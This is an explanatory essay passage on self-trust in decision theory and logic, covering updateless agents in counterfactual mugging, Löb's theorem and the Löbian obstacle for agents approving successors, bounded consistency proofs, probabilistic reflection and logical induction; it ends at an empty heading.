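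Evidence can correct an updateless agent's bad prior, because the agent ignores evidence only when its prior gives it a reason to. In a variant by Demski and colleagues, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Suppose all ten practice tosses land heads, so the probability of another head is 11/12, just above the 10/11 threshold. If Omega rewards the agent for what it would do after seeing these same tosses, the updateless agent refuses to pay, as an ordinary learner would. But if Omega bases the reward on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice results it might have seen, the agent pays despite the ten heads.

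The prior can also supply bad reasons. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated credences. In the $10 version of the mugging, any reward worth more than $45 makes refusing the better policy. The agent will keep refusing even after a lifetime on Earth without meeting a lizard, though an ordinary learner would have dropped the Lizard World hypothesis long before. The lizards respond only to the agent's policy, so the problem is fair, the first theorem applies, and the agent has no reason to modify itself.

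A commenter objected that such worlds might be cancelled out by others that punish the same behaviour. The reply conceded that the original claim was too strong, but maintained that imaginary possibilities would often influence an agent with a broad prior more than what it knows about its own situation. The problem is likely to be worse for agents with limited computing power. In the leading mathematical model of such agents, an agent's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it hasn't had time to think.

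As a remedy, Demski proposes letting the prior change. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* allows some changes to it without updating fully on the evidence. This would help in a version of the mugging where Omega returns every week forever, citing the same toss and asking for another $100. A strictly updateless agent pays every time, but an agent that slowly absorbs its observations into its prior eventually stops. However, an agent that foresees such a change may have a reason to prevent it, so the remedy gives up some of the stability that the theorem was meant to establish. Others in the discussion doubt that any general rule can distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones.

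### Whether paying is itself the mistake

Many people think that an agent who has seen the coin land heads should keep the $10. Both the agent and Omega know that the agent won't receive the $100. On this view, the theory is stable because it gives the wrong answer in the case that made its rivals unstable.

A more conciliatory view is that the two sides are answering different questions. On this view, paying is the best policy and refusing is the best act, and a theory of policies needn't compete with a theory of acts. In the later essay *Coherent Care*, Demski attributes this position to Daniel Herrmann and finds something similar in William MacAskill's criticism of a related theory.

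Demski rejects the reconciliation. One argument is that we should test a decision procedure by its average result over a whole problem, and agents who pay do better on average in the mugging. That won't persuade a critic, because the average includes an outcome that the agent knows did not happen, and the dispute is over whether that outcome should still count. A stronger argument is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another. Before the toss, an agent who will refuse the mugger would pay to restrain its better-informed later self, much as the risk-averse agent wanted a price ceiling.

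Even so, Demski concedes that having to supply a prior is "a real cost of UDT", since causal and evidential theories work from the agent's present beliefs alone. Demski also concedes that an agent may be entitled to refuse if it cares only about what happens in the real world, because such an agent learns which outcomes matter to it when it learns how the coin landed. Demski says that this idea is not fully worked out.

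The dispute limits what the theorem can add. An agent that values policies by their expected utility before the toss, and can bind itself, will want to bind itself to pay on heads unless it would pay anyway. In this problem, then, such an agent passes the test exactly when it would pay the $10. Anyone who thinks paying is irrational should therefore count the pass against the theory, while those who already think it rational learn nothing from it.

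## A proof system cannot vouch for its own proofs

Before Demski and colleagues' work, researchers studied logical agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some criterion. Such an agent can trust a later version of itself only if it trusts that version's proofs. Logicians had known since the 1930s that proof systems have trouble showing that even their own proofs can be trusted.

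Unlike Carnap's methods, a proof system can't estimate its own accuracy, but some proof systems can express the simpler question of whether they will ever prove a contradiction. The usual example is *Peano arithmetic*, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Mathematicians can derive nearly all the ordinary facts about whole numbers in PA. But its symbols refer only to numbers, so it isn't obvious how a statement in PA could be about proofs.

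### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

Gödel's solution was to give every formula a code number. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, use a simple scheme of this kind, in which every formula is a string of the letters *a* and *b*. They list the strings by length and then alphabetically, and a string's code is its place in the list, counting from 0: 0 for the empty string, 1 for *a*, 2 for *b*, 3 for *aa*, 4 for *ab*. Operations on strings then become arithmetic. For example, adding *b* to the end of a string doubles its code and adds 2, so adding *b* to *a* gives 1 × 2 + 2 = 4, the code of *ab*.

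A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. Proofs are written in the same letters as formulas, so they have code numbers too. A computer can check whether a given number codes a proof of a given formula, and we can write this check in PA as a long but ordinary statement about sums and products. "A is provable", abbreviated □A, then means that some number codes a proof of A.

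A sentence can even describe itself without using a word like "this". Let F be any property of code numbers that PA can express. For a formula with code *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the code of the sentence we get by replacing the formula's free variable with the numeral for *x*. The formula "*d*(*x*) has property F" has a code, say *k*. Replacing its variable with the numeral for *k* gives the sentence "*d*(*k*) has property F". By the definition of *d*, *d*(*k*) is the code of this sentence, so the sentence is true exactly if its own code has property F.

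### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

In classical logic, a system is consistent if and only if it never proves 0 = 1. The standard consistency statement for a system S, written Con(S), is therefore "no number codes a proof in S of 0 = 1". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system can't prove its own consistency statement if it contains enough arithmetic and is *recursively axiomatised*, meaning that a computer could list its axioms.

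Löb's theorem is more general: if a system proves "if A is provable, then A", it already proves A. As Ahrenbach (2024) recounts in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, the theorem began with a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had studied a sentence that is true exactly if it is unprovable, and Henkin asked whether a sentence that is true exactly if it is provable has a proof. Either answer looks possible, since the sentence is true if it has a proof and false if it doesn't. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it has a proof, which follows from the theorem.

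His argument uses three facts about provability, the *derivability conditions*:

- Necessitation: if S proves A, then S also proves □A. A computer can check the proof of A, and S can reproduce the check.
- Distribution: S proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. One joins the two proofs and adds a line.
- Introspection: S proves □A → □□A. This is Necessitation carried out inside S.

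Suppose S proves □A → A for some statement A. The construction above gives a sentence L that S proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then A".

| Step | What S proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | The construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → A)) | Necessitation, from step 1 |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Distribution, used twice on step 2 |
| 4 | □L → □□L | Introspection |
| 5 | □L → □A | Steps 3 and 4 |
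| 6 | □L → A | Step 5 and the assumption □A → A |
| 7 | L | Steps 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □L | Necessitation, from step 7 |
| 9 | A | Steps 6 and 8 |

The argument uses the assumption only at step 6. Without it, S can show that a proof of L would lead to a proof of A, but not that it would imply A.

Gödel's theorem follows if we let A be 0 = 1. Since S can refute 0 = 1, the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(S), the statement that 0 = 1 is not provable. If S proved Con(S), by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

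Soundness is harder to express than consistency, because a consistent system of this kind can't define truth for its own language. Logicians therefore express it with the statements □A → A, one for every sentence A. If S proved all of them, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent. If S is sound, we can safely add these statements to it as axioms, but this creates a new system, and the statements don't cover proofs that use the new axioms.

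### A proof of consistency is evidence of inconsistency

A classical, recursively axiomatised system with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, in the standard formulation, if and only if it is inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof in a consistent system, and an inconsistent system proves everything. The probability that the system proves its own consistency is therefore 0 if it is consistent and 1 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio in favour of consistency is 0. Unlike the fortune-teller's "Yes", which was worthless as evidence, such a proof refutes the system, and anyone who learns of one should reject the system however confident they were in it before.

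By the same reasoning, if a system cannot prove its own consistency, it is consistent. But no search can establish that such a proof doesn't exist. To know that, a person would already have to know that the system is consistent. A search can show only that no proof has turned up so far, which is much the same evidence as finding no contradiction so far.

A consistent system can also prove that it is inconsistent. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (Cheng, 2026) discusses the example of PA with the extra axiom that PA is inconsistent. If this axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency by *reductio ad absurdum*, which it can't do if it is consistent. So the enlarged system is consistent if PA is. But it proves its own inconsistency, because it has all of PA's axioms, and any contradiction that follows from them is also a contradiction in the enlarged system. For each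 particular number, the system can prove that this number doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, yet it also proves that some number does. These claims never produce a contradiction, because a finite proof can't combine infinitely many results.

This system's verdict on its own consistency is false, but the system is still a bad one, because it proves a false statement. In fact any system in the class that proves its own inconsistency is unsound. Either the statement is true, and the system is inconsistent, or the statement is false, and the system has proved it. The possible combinations look like this, assuming that PA is sound:

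| System | Proves that it is consistent? | Proves that it is inconsistent? | Consistent? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| PA + "all swans are white" | No | No | Yes | No |
| PA + "PA is inconsistent" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA + "0 = 1" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If correctness means soundness, either answer shows that the system is incorrect. A sound system proves neither, but some unsound systems also prove neither, as the swan example shows. So PA's inability to vouch for itself is not evidence against it, because every sound system in the class has the same inability.

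### Weak systems and unusual consistency statements

Gödel's theorem has exceptions among weaker systems, and the logician Dan Willard constructed consistent ones that prove their own consistency. They handle much of arithmetic through subtraction and division, and they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. This blocks the usual argument for Introspection. A proof that A is provable is generally much longer than the proof of A, so the number that encodes it is much larger. A system that can't prove that large enough numbers exist can't prove that there is such a code. If one of Willard's systems can prove that every two numbers have a sum, it can verify its consistency only for restricted kinds of proof, so a system that covers ordinary proofs must be unable to prove that too.

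Willard's systems prove their own consistency using an axiom which states, roughly, that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including this one. Unlike PA, these systems can prove their own consistency and still be consistent. But the proof is poor evidence of consistency, because a designer could add a similar axiom to a bad system, and a system that the axiom made inconsistent would also prove its own consistency. The reason to believe that Willard's systems are consistent is that he proved it from outside them.

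Even these systems can't prove that all their proofs are sound. Suppose a system proves □A → A for every sentence A, and let G be a sentence that it proves equivalent to "G is not provable". From □G the system can derive G, and from G that G is not provable. So it proves that G is not provable. Since this is equivalent to G, it also proves G, and by Necessitation it proves that G is provable, which is a contradiction. This argument uses neither Distribution nor Introspection, so weakening the arithmetic as Willard did doesn't avoid the contradiction.

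PA can prove statements that look like assertions of its consistency but express it in a non-standard way. J. Barkley Rosser's definition of provability, for example, counts a proof only if no proof of the opposite statement has a smaller code. Let *k* be the code of a PA proof that 0 ≠ 1. If PA is consistent, it can prove that none of the finitely many numbers below *k* codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a code larger than *k* doesn't count, because the proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller code. So PA proves that 0 = 1 has no proof that counts. Solomon Feferman obtained a similar result in 1960 with a description of PA's axioms that includes each axiom only if the axioms up to that point are consistent.

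If PA is consistent, these definitions apply to the same proofs and axioms as the standard ones. But they exclude contradictions by definition, and an inconsistent system would prove the same statements. Proving them therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence for or against consistency.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff ran into Löb's theorem while trying to design agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals. Their draft, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), described the problem now called the *Löbian obstacle*.

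Suppose an agent reasons in a system S and acts only once it has proved in S that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that also reasons in S and follows the same rule. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent has to infer from this that the action will be safe. That inference requires □A → A, where A is the statement that the action is safe and □A is the statement that S proves A. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove □A → A only if it can already prove A. It would therefore have to check every action the successor might take, and there would be little point in building a successor that can find proofs the agent can't.

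According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay that disputes how serious the problem is, such an agent can trust only reasoners whose systems are strictly weaker than its own. Let PA₁ be PA plus the claim that PA is sound, and let PA₂ be PA₁ plus the claim that PA₁ is sound. An agent that reasons in PA₂ can approve a successor that reasons in PA₁, which can approve one that reasons in PA. The line then ends, unless the next agent reasons in only part of PA. Starting with a stronger system only postpones the end. Even if we index the systems by infinite ordinals, the line is finite, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

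If S is sound and the successor follows its rule, all the successor's actions will be safe, but the agent still can't prove that they will be.

### Weaver's four paradoxes

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes four versions of the problem, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, a machine reasons in S and is allowed to act once it has verified a statement A.

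In the paradox of *naturalistic trust*, the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons, but it can infer only that A is provable in S. To act on A, it has to get the proof from the assistant and check every line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.

*Reflective trust* raises the same difficulty without an assistant. The machine may have a short proof that A is provable, but it can't act on this because the proof of A itself is astronomically long. Weaver notes that a designer can handle both cases by changing the machine's permissions so that whenever A permits an action, "A is provable" permits it too.

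That change doesn't help with *reflectively coherent trust*. Suppose the machine needs to verify that every number has some property, and it has proved that, for each number *n*, the statement "*n* has the property" is provable. It still may not be able to prove that every number has the property, or even that this general statement is provable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a better system could always infer the general statement from the provability of each instance.

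Weaver proves that no consistent, recursively axiomatised system S containing PA can always move from proving that every instance of a statement is provable in S to proving the general statement. For example, S can prove that, for each number, "this number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S" is provable in S. If the number doesn't code such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so S proves it. If the number does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number doesn't. If S could always move from the instances to the general statement, it would prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. S would then have proved its own consistency, which it can't do.

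In the paradox of *disjunctive trust*, the machine proves "either A is true or A is provable" but not which. Each half would permit the action under the revised rule, but the disjunction doesn't. Fixing this by having the machine ignore all references to provability would turn some true statements into false ones. For example, PA proves that if its own consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. Removing both mentions of provability gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

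These cases show that a machine can't automatically use its designer's trust in S. The designer can extend the permissions one kind of statement at a time, but needs a principled way to decide when to stop. Weaver's remedy replaces provability with a looser notion of assertibility, and others have tried using probabilities or limiting the length of proofs.

Ahrenbach argues that the same obstacle affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Several of them assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that an agent who knows something knows that they know it. If we add a Löb sentence for every statement, the agent knows everything, true or false. Defenders can reply that these logics don't contain such sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people understand self-referential sentences, and that common knowledge, a standard notion in the field, is already defined self-referentially: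 a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that it is common knowledge. That example doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the definition of common knowledge uses self-reference only in a positive position, while a Löb sentence refers to itself in the "if" part of a conditional, which causes the trouble.

### Believing in soundness without proving it

Most mathematicians accept PA and also believe that it is consistent, so that belief must come from somewhere other than a proof in PA. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent could likewise hold a belief in its own soundness outside its proof system. The agent's symbols refer to its environment only through an interpretation, and whether its rules preserve truth under that interpretation depends on more than logic. The agent would therefore test its belief in soundness against experience and revise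 it when it failed. It could then accept another agent's proof for the same reason that it accepts its own.

A commenter objected that this only creates a larger system, consisting of the old one plus the belief that the old one is sound. An agent with that belief can trust reasoners who use the old system, but not reasoners who also hold the belief, so it still can't trust itself. The essay's author replied that a successor doesn't need the belief, because its actions depend only on proofs in the old system. The agent can therefore delegate to a successor without the belief, but that successor can't approve one of its own, because approving a successor requires the belief. The belief therefore adds only one generation of successors.

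Alan Turing and Feferman had earlier studied what happens if we keep adding such beliefs. A *reflection principle* for S is a formal statement that its proofs are sound. Local reflection consists of the statements □A → A, one for each sentence A. Uniform reflection also covers formulas with a variable, so that if "*n* has the property" is provable for each number *n*, then every number has the property. Uniform reflection supplies the step that Weaver's machine couldn't take. Adding a reflection principle for S produces a stronger system. We can then add a reflection principle for that system, and so on through infinitely many stages.

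Turing proved that if one keeps adding consistency statements, every true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical check" follows at some stage. But as Cheng notes, the result depends on how one writes down the infinite stages. For each true statement, Turing's proof uses a specially chosen description of a stage, and that description is legitimate only if the statement is true. A person would therefore have to know that the statement is true before they could know that the stage is trustworthy.

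More recent work building on Feferman's programme starts from arithmetic with a truth predicate and adds a hierarchy of reflection principles. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) points out that this process yields no new theorems after the stage indexed by the ordinal Γ₀. It also argues that the extra strength then comes from the reflection principles themselves and no longer from the idea that calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it.

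### Whether accepting a system commits us to its soundness

Philosophers who defend the *implicit commitment thesis* hold that anyone who accepts a system is already committed to its soundness, even though the system can't prove it. It would be odd to assert every theorem of PA while doubting that the theorems are true. But *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), an earlier paper by Łełyk and Nicolai, reports general agreement that nobody has satisfactorily analyzed the step from a system to its reflection principle.

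Łełyk and Nicolai derive it from two assumptions about commitment. Under the first, Invariance, two sets of axioms carry the same commitments if a very weak theory can show that proofs from either set convert efficiently into proofs from the other. Under the second, Reflection, if a very weak theory proves that every numerical instance of a formula is an axiom, then anyone who accepts the axioms is also committed to the general statement.

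Neither assumption seems to add much on its own, but together they give uniform reflection. For any formula expressing a property, and any particular numbers *n* and *x*, a system such as PA can prove "if *n* codes a proof that *x* has the property, then *x* has the property". If *n* codes such a proof, the system can prove that *x* has the property. Otherwise, the system can prove that *n* doesn't code such a proof. We can therefore add all these statements as axioms without changing what the system proves. By Reflection, anyone who accepts the new list is committed to the claim that the statement holds for all *n* and *x*, which is uniform reflection for that formula. By Invariance, anyone who accepts the original axioms has the same commitment.

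Someone who doubts that the instances justify the generalisation will probably reject one of the assumptions. *Finitists*, for example, have a reason for this doubt. They accept a weak system called primitive recursive arithmetic but reject PA, because they regard induction over arbitrary properties of all the numbers as unjustified. Adding uniform reflection to the weak system gives all of PA, so if accepting a system commits people to uniform reflection, finitists are committed to the system they reject.

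Brauer (2022) instead defends the thesis for local reflection, using an argument from mathematical certainty, and answers an objection by the philosopher Walter Dean. Local reflection is weaker and wouldn't lead the finitist to PA. But it includes consistency as a special case, since "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is one of its instances.

Even if the thesis is right, it concerns what people should accept given that they already accept a system. By the same principle, someone who accepted PA plus the claim that PA is inconsistent would be committed to the soundness of a system that proves itself inconsistent, which would expose a conflict in their beliefs. Someone who accepted a system with less obvious faults, such as PA plus the swan axiom, would be equally committed to its soundness but would feel no conflict. Implicit commitment explains why it is reasonable for people who trust PA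 to believe that it is consistent, but it isn't independent evidence that PA deserves their trust.

### Whether a stronger system's certificate is better evidence

Another way to support a system is to prove its consistency in a different one. *ZFC*, the standard axiomatic set theory, proves that PA is consistent. But anyone who relies on that proof has to trust ZFC, and ZFC can't certify itself either. Cheng points out that requiring every certifier to be certified leads to an infinite regress, which no finite agent could complete.

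The ZFC proof that PA is consistent is also weak evidence, because it would exist whether or not PA was consistent. ZFC contains a translation of PA, so if PA were inconsistent, ZFC would be too, and it would then prove everything, including that PA is consistent. The proof therefore supports PA's consistency only to the extent that a person has reason to think ZFC is sound, and someone who doubts PA should doubt ZFC at least as much.

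Some outside proofs are still useful. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA's consistency using only elementary reasoning about finite objects and one principle of induction along an infinite ordering longer than that of the whole numbers. His methods are weaker than PA in some respects and stronger in others, so a person might have separate reasons for trusting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who hasn't heard of the proof is 90% confident that PA is consistent and 95% confident that Gentzen's methods are. The proof shows that PA is consistent if his methods are, so the person should be at least as confident in PA as in the methods. They have to become more confident in PA, less confident in the methods, or both. If their reasons for trusting the methods were good and didn't depend on PA, most of the change should be an increase in their confidence in PA.

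Cheng's reasons for preferring PA plus "PA is consistent" to PA plus the negation of that statement are partly of this kind. The first extension adds strength, since PA can't reproduce it by translation, and it fits into the hierarchy of systems that mathematicians use. The second adds no comparable strength. But Cheng assumes from the outset that PA is consistent, and his argument that the second extension is unsound is meant for people who already accept the ordinary interpretation of arithmetic. He gives them good reasons to choose between the two extensions, but not to trust PA in the first place.

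## Weaker forms of self-trust that avoid Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true, but Löb's theorem doesn't rule out weaker claims. A system can prove that the conclusions of its short proofs are true, or use probabilities to estimate its own reliability. It can also claim that its theorems have some property weaker than truth. An agent deciding whether to rely on a successor might be able to use any of these instead of a soundness proof.

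### Consistency up to a fixed length

For a system T and a number *n*, let Con(T, *n*) be the statement that T has no proof of 0 = 1 with *n* or fewer symbols. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it can prove each of these statements by checking every string of up to that length. But even with a two-letter alphabet, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 symbols to check.

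The logician Pavel Pudlák found a much shorter proof. A proof with *n* symbols contains only formulas with at most *n* symbols, and T can define truth for formulas of limited size, though not for all its formulas. T can therefore show that proofs this short start from true axioms and that each step preserves truth, so none of them ends in 0 = 1. According to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021), Pudlák eventually reduced the proof's length to a constant multiple of *n*.

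Pudlák also showed that the proof can't be much shorter than that. Under a suitable formalisation of arithmetic, a consistent T needs at least *n*/(log *n*)² symbols, up to a constant factor, to prove Con(T, *n*). The argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence that is true exactly if it has no short proof in T. T can prove that this sentence follows from Con(T, *n*), so if T had a very short proof of Con(T, *n*), it would also have a short proof of the sentence. The sentence would then be false, and T could refute it by checking that proof, so T would be inconsistent.

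The lower bound means that this kind of self-trust can require extremely long proofs. In a 2018 discussion about how to convince Edward Nelson, a mathematician who doubted that PA is consistent, Timothy Chow asked about the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied with Pudlák's bound, which implies that a PA proof of Chow's statement would need something like 2⁹⁸⁰ symbols, so nobody could write it down.

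One objection is that finding such a proof would be evidence of inconsistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, including Con(T, *n*), and it can do so briefly by deriving a contradiction and then inferring the statement from it. If deriving the contradiction takes 1,000 symbols, the whole proof needs only a few more to write down the statement, even if *n* is a billion. For some *n*, then, every inconsistent system proves Con(T, *n*) in fewer than *n* symbols, while perhaps only some consistent systems do.

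Pudlák's bounds show how far this objection goes:

- If the proof is shorter than the lower bound allows, T is certainly inconsistent. For *n* equal to a billion, the bound is about 1.1 million symbols if we take the unknown constant to be 1.
- If the proof is longer than that but still shorter than *n*, its weight depends on how many consistent systems have one. Suppose that half of them do and that someone is 90% confident that T is consistent. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so their confidence should fall to about 82%.
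- If someone gets the proof by following Pudlák's general method, they would have got it whether or not T was consistent. The likelihood ratio is 1.

So the objection is right about unusually short proofs, and no proof of Con(T, *n*) in T is evidence for consistency. It would be more impressive if T could prove in *n* symbols that it has no contradiction of up to *n*² symbols, but by Pudlák's lower bound no consistent T can continue to do this as *n* grows. A computer search through all the short proofs would be evidence, because it would have found any contradiction among them, but that evidence would come from the search and not from T's proof of Con(T, *n*).

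Limiting the length of proofs also doesn't let a system trust itself at every length at once. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, based on work by Andrew Critch. Suppose there is a statement for each number *k*, and a system proves that, for all large *k*, the *k*th statement is true if it has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Then for all large enough *k*, the system proves the *k*th statement in at most *k* symbols. If every statement is 0 = 1, a system that trusts its proofs in this way therefore proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

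For some statements this is harmless because, unlike in arithmetic, finding a proof of the statement makes it true. Suppose a program cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate causes the opponent to cooperate. The bounded theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists if *k* is large enough, so both programs cooperate.

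### Near-perfect knowledge of one's own probabilities

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing proof with probability. Their reasoner assigns a probability P(A) to every sentence A, including sentences about P itself. It should satisfy the following *reflection principle* for all sentences A and all fractions *a* and *b* (despite the name, it isn't one of the soundness statements that Turing and Feferman studied):

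if *a* < P(A) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(A) < *b*") = 1

If the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it can't be certain that it is exactly 0.7. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* described the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that such a language can't define its own truth.

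A self-referential sentence shows why the principle has to leave this small gap. Let G be true exactly if P(G) is below 0.5. If P(G) were below 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5. But if the reasoner were certain of this exact value, it would conclude that G is false, and P(G) would again be 0. The reflection principle avoids the contradiction because it makes the reasoner certain only that P(G) is extremely close to 0.5. The reasoner can then give probability 0.5 to P(G) being very slightly below 0.5, which is consistent with P(G) being 0.5.

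The principle has two weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable probabilities exist, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to compute them. The reasoner also can't be certain that it satisfies the principle. If it were certain that it obeyed both the principle and the laws of probability, it could work through the argument about G and conclude that P(G) is exactly 0.5, which brings back the contradiction. So the difficulty that Gödel and Löb found for proofs returns when the reasoner considers its own reflection principle.

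The principle also concerns how well a reasoner knows its own probabilities, not whether they are accurate. A reasoner can know very precisely that it gives a 99% probability to a false claim. The existence proof works for any consistent set of axioms, including one that says all swans are white, so a reasoner can satisfy the principle and give that claim a probability of 1. Satisfying the principle is therefore hardly evidence that a reasoner's other beliefs are correct.

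### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction gives a reasoner both self-trust and guarantees about accuracy. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. Each day, a slow process of deduction publishes more theorems.

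A trader is a program that sees the prices and decides what to buy and sell. It *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't, judged at each stage by every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day, and once the theorem appears, each further share brings a profit of 50 cents. Its gains are unlimited, although it never risked more than it spent before the theorem appeared. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit if the trader's computing time grows no faster than a power of the number of days.

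Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to construct a logical inductor. They require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that would buy a share at one price and sell it at another does neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single large trader and sets each day's prices so that the large trader can't make a significant profit.

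Many good properties follow. Prices converge, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The reasoner is well calibrated, which means roughly that claims priced at 30 cents turn out true about 30% of the time. If no efficient method can predict the later digits of π, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular one being a 7.

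### What a logical inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own current prices. Suppose each sentence in a series is true exactly when its price on a certain day is below 80 cents. The inductor eventually prices these sentences extremely close to 80 cents, and no efficient trader can tell whether a price will be above or below that mark.

It also trusts its future prices. If A is a mathematical claim and *p* is a probability, the self-trust theorem says roughly that

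P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > *p*) ≳ *p*

If the reasoner learns that it will later give A a probability above 0.9, it should therefore give A a probability of about 0.9 or more now. The sign ≳ allows a shortfall that disappears over time. Strictly, the theorem applies to a series of claims, one for each day, that a program can generate quickly, so it guarantees nothing about a particular claim on a particular day.

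The exact theorem also replaces "above *p*" with a condition that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past *p*. With a sharp cutoff, the theorem would fail for a sentence that is true exactly if its later price is below 80 cents. A reasoner that learns the later price will be above 80 cents can infer that this sentence is false, so it should not give the sentence a probability of 0.8. The gradual condition avoids the problem because the later price will be so close to 80 cents that the condition hardly takes effect.

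A logical inductor based on PA also comes to trust PA, within limits. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day *n* that PA has no proof of a contradiction of length *f*(*n*) or less approaches 1 as *n* grows. The inductor does not need the enormous proofs that Pudlák's bound requires. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner would do as well on this test if it assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction. But the inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If a program can quickly list a sequence of inconsistent theories, the inductor's probability on day *n* that the *n*th theory is inconsistent approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the contradictions are too long for anyone to have found.

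A logical inductor's opinion about other theories is therefore evidence about them, because in the long run it differs between consistent and inconsistent ones. This doesn't hold for the theory the inductor itself is based on. If that theory is inconsistent, the deductive process eventually outputs a contradiction, and no assignment of truth values fits everything it has output. After that, no trader counts as making further gains, so no trader exploits the market, and any prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

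The reasoner gives up certainty about consistency in general. Its probability for "PA has no contradiction of any length" approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1. It also can't always become certain of a general claim by accepting all its instances, since no computable reasoner can do that and have logically consistent beliefs in the limit. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical.

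### How much of the support comes from self-trust

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the logical induction paper, Garrabrant and colleagues list a logical inductor's strong trust in its own reasoning as one of its virtues. But the main reason to believe a logical inductor is that it resists exploitation.

By comparison, consider a reasoner that never changes its mind. It gives a probability of 0.5 to every mathematical claim that isn't about its own beliefs, and it knows that it always will. This reasoner passes the self-trust test on all these claims. If *p* is below 0.5, learning that its later probability will be above *p* leaves its current probability at 0.5, which is high enough. If *p* is 0.5 or more, it never learns that its later probability will be above *p*. But it also prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, which is the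 same mistake the first trader profited from.

If we know that a reasoner is a logical inductor, its self-trust is no further evidence for its method, because the logical induction criterion already implies it. If we don't know this, self-trust is weak evidence, because stubborn reasoners have it too. Persistent failure would be more informative, because a trader could exploit the prices of a reasoner whose self-trust kept falling short by more than some fixed amount. However, no finite record could prove that the failure would continue.

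The theorem may still support the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, then proved that it also meets ten of their other requirements, including self-trust. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. That seems fair, since they didn't have to adjust the criterion to get self-trust. But calibration and learning from patterns support it more because, unlike self-trust, they require the reasoner to learn.

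### Assertibility in place of truth

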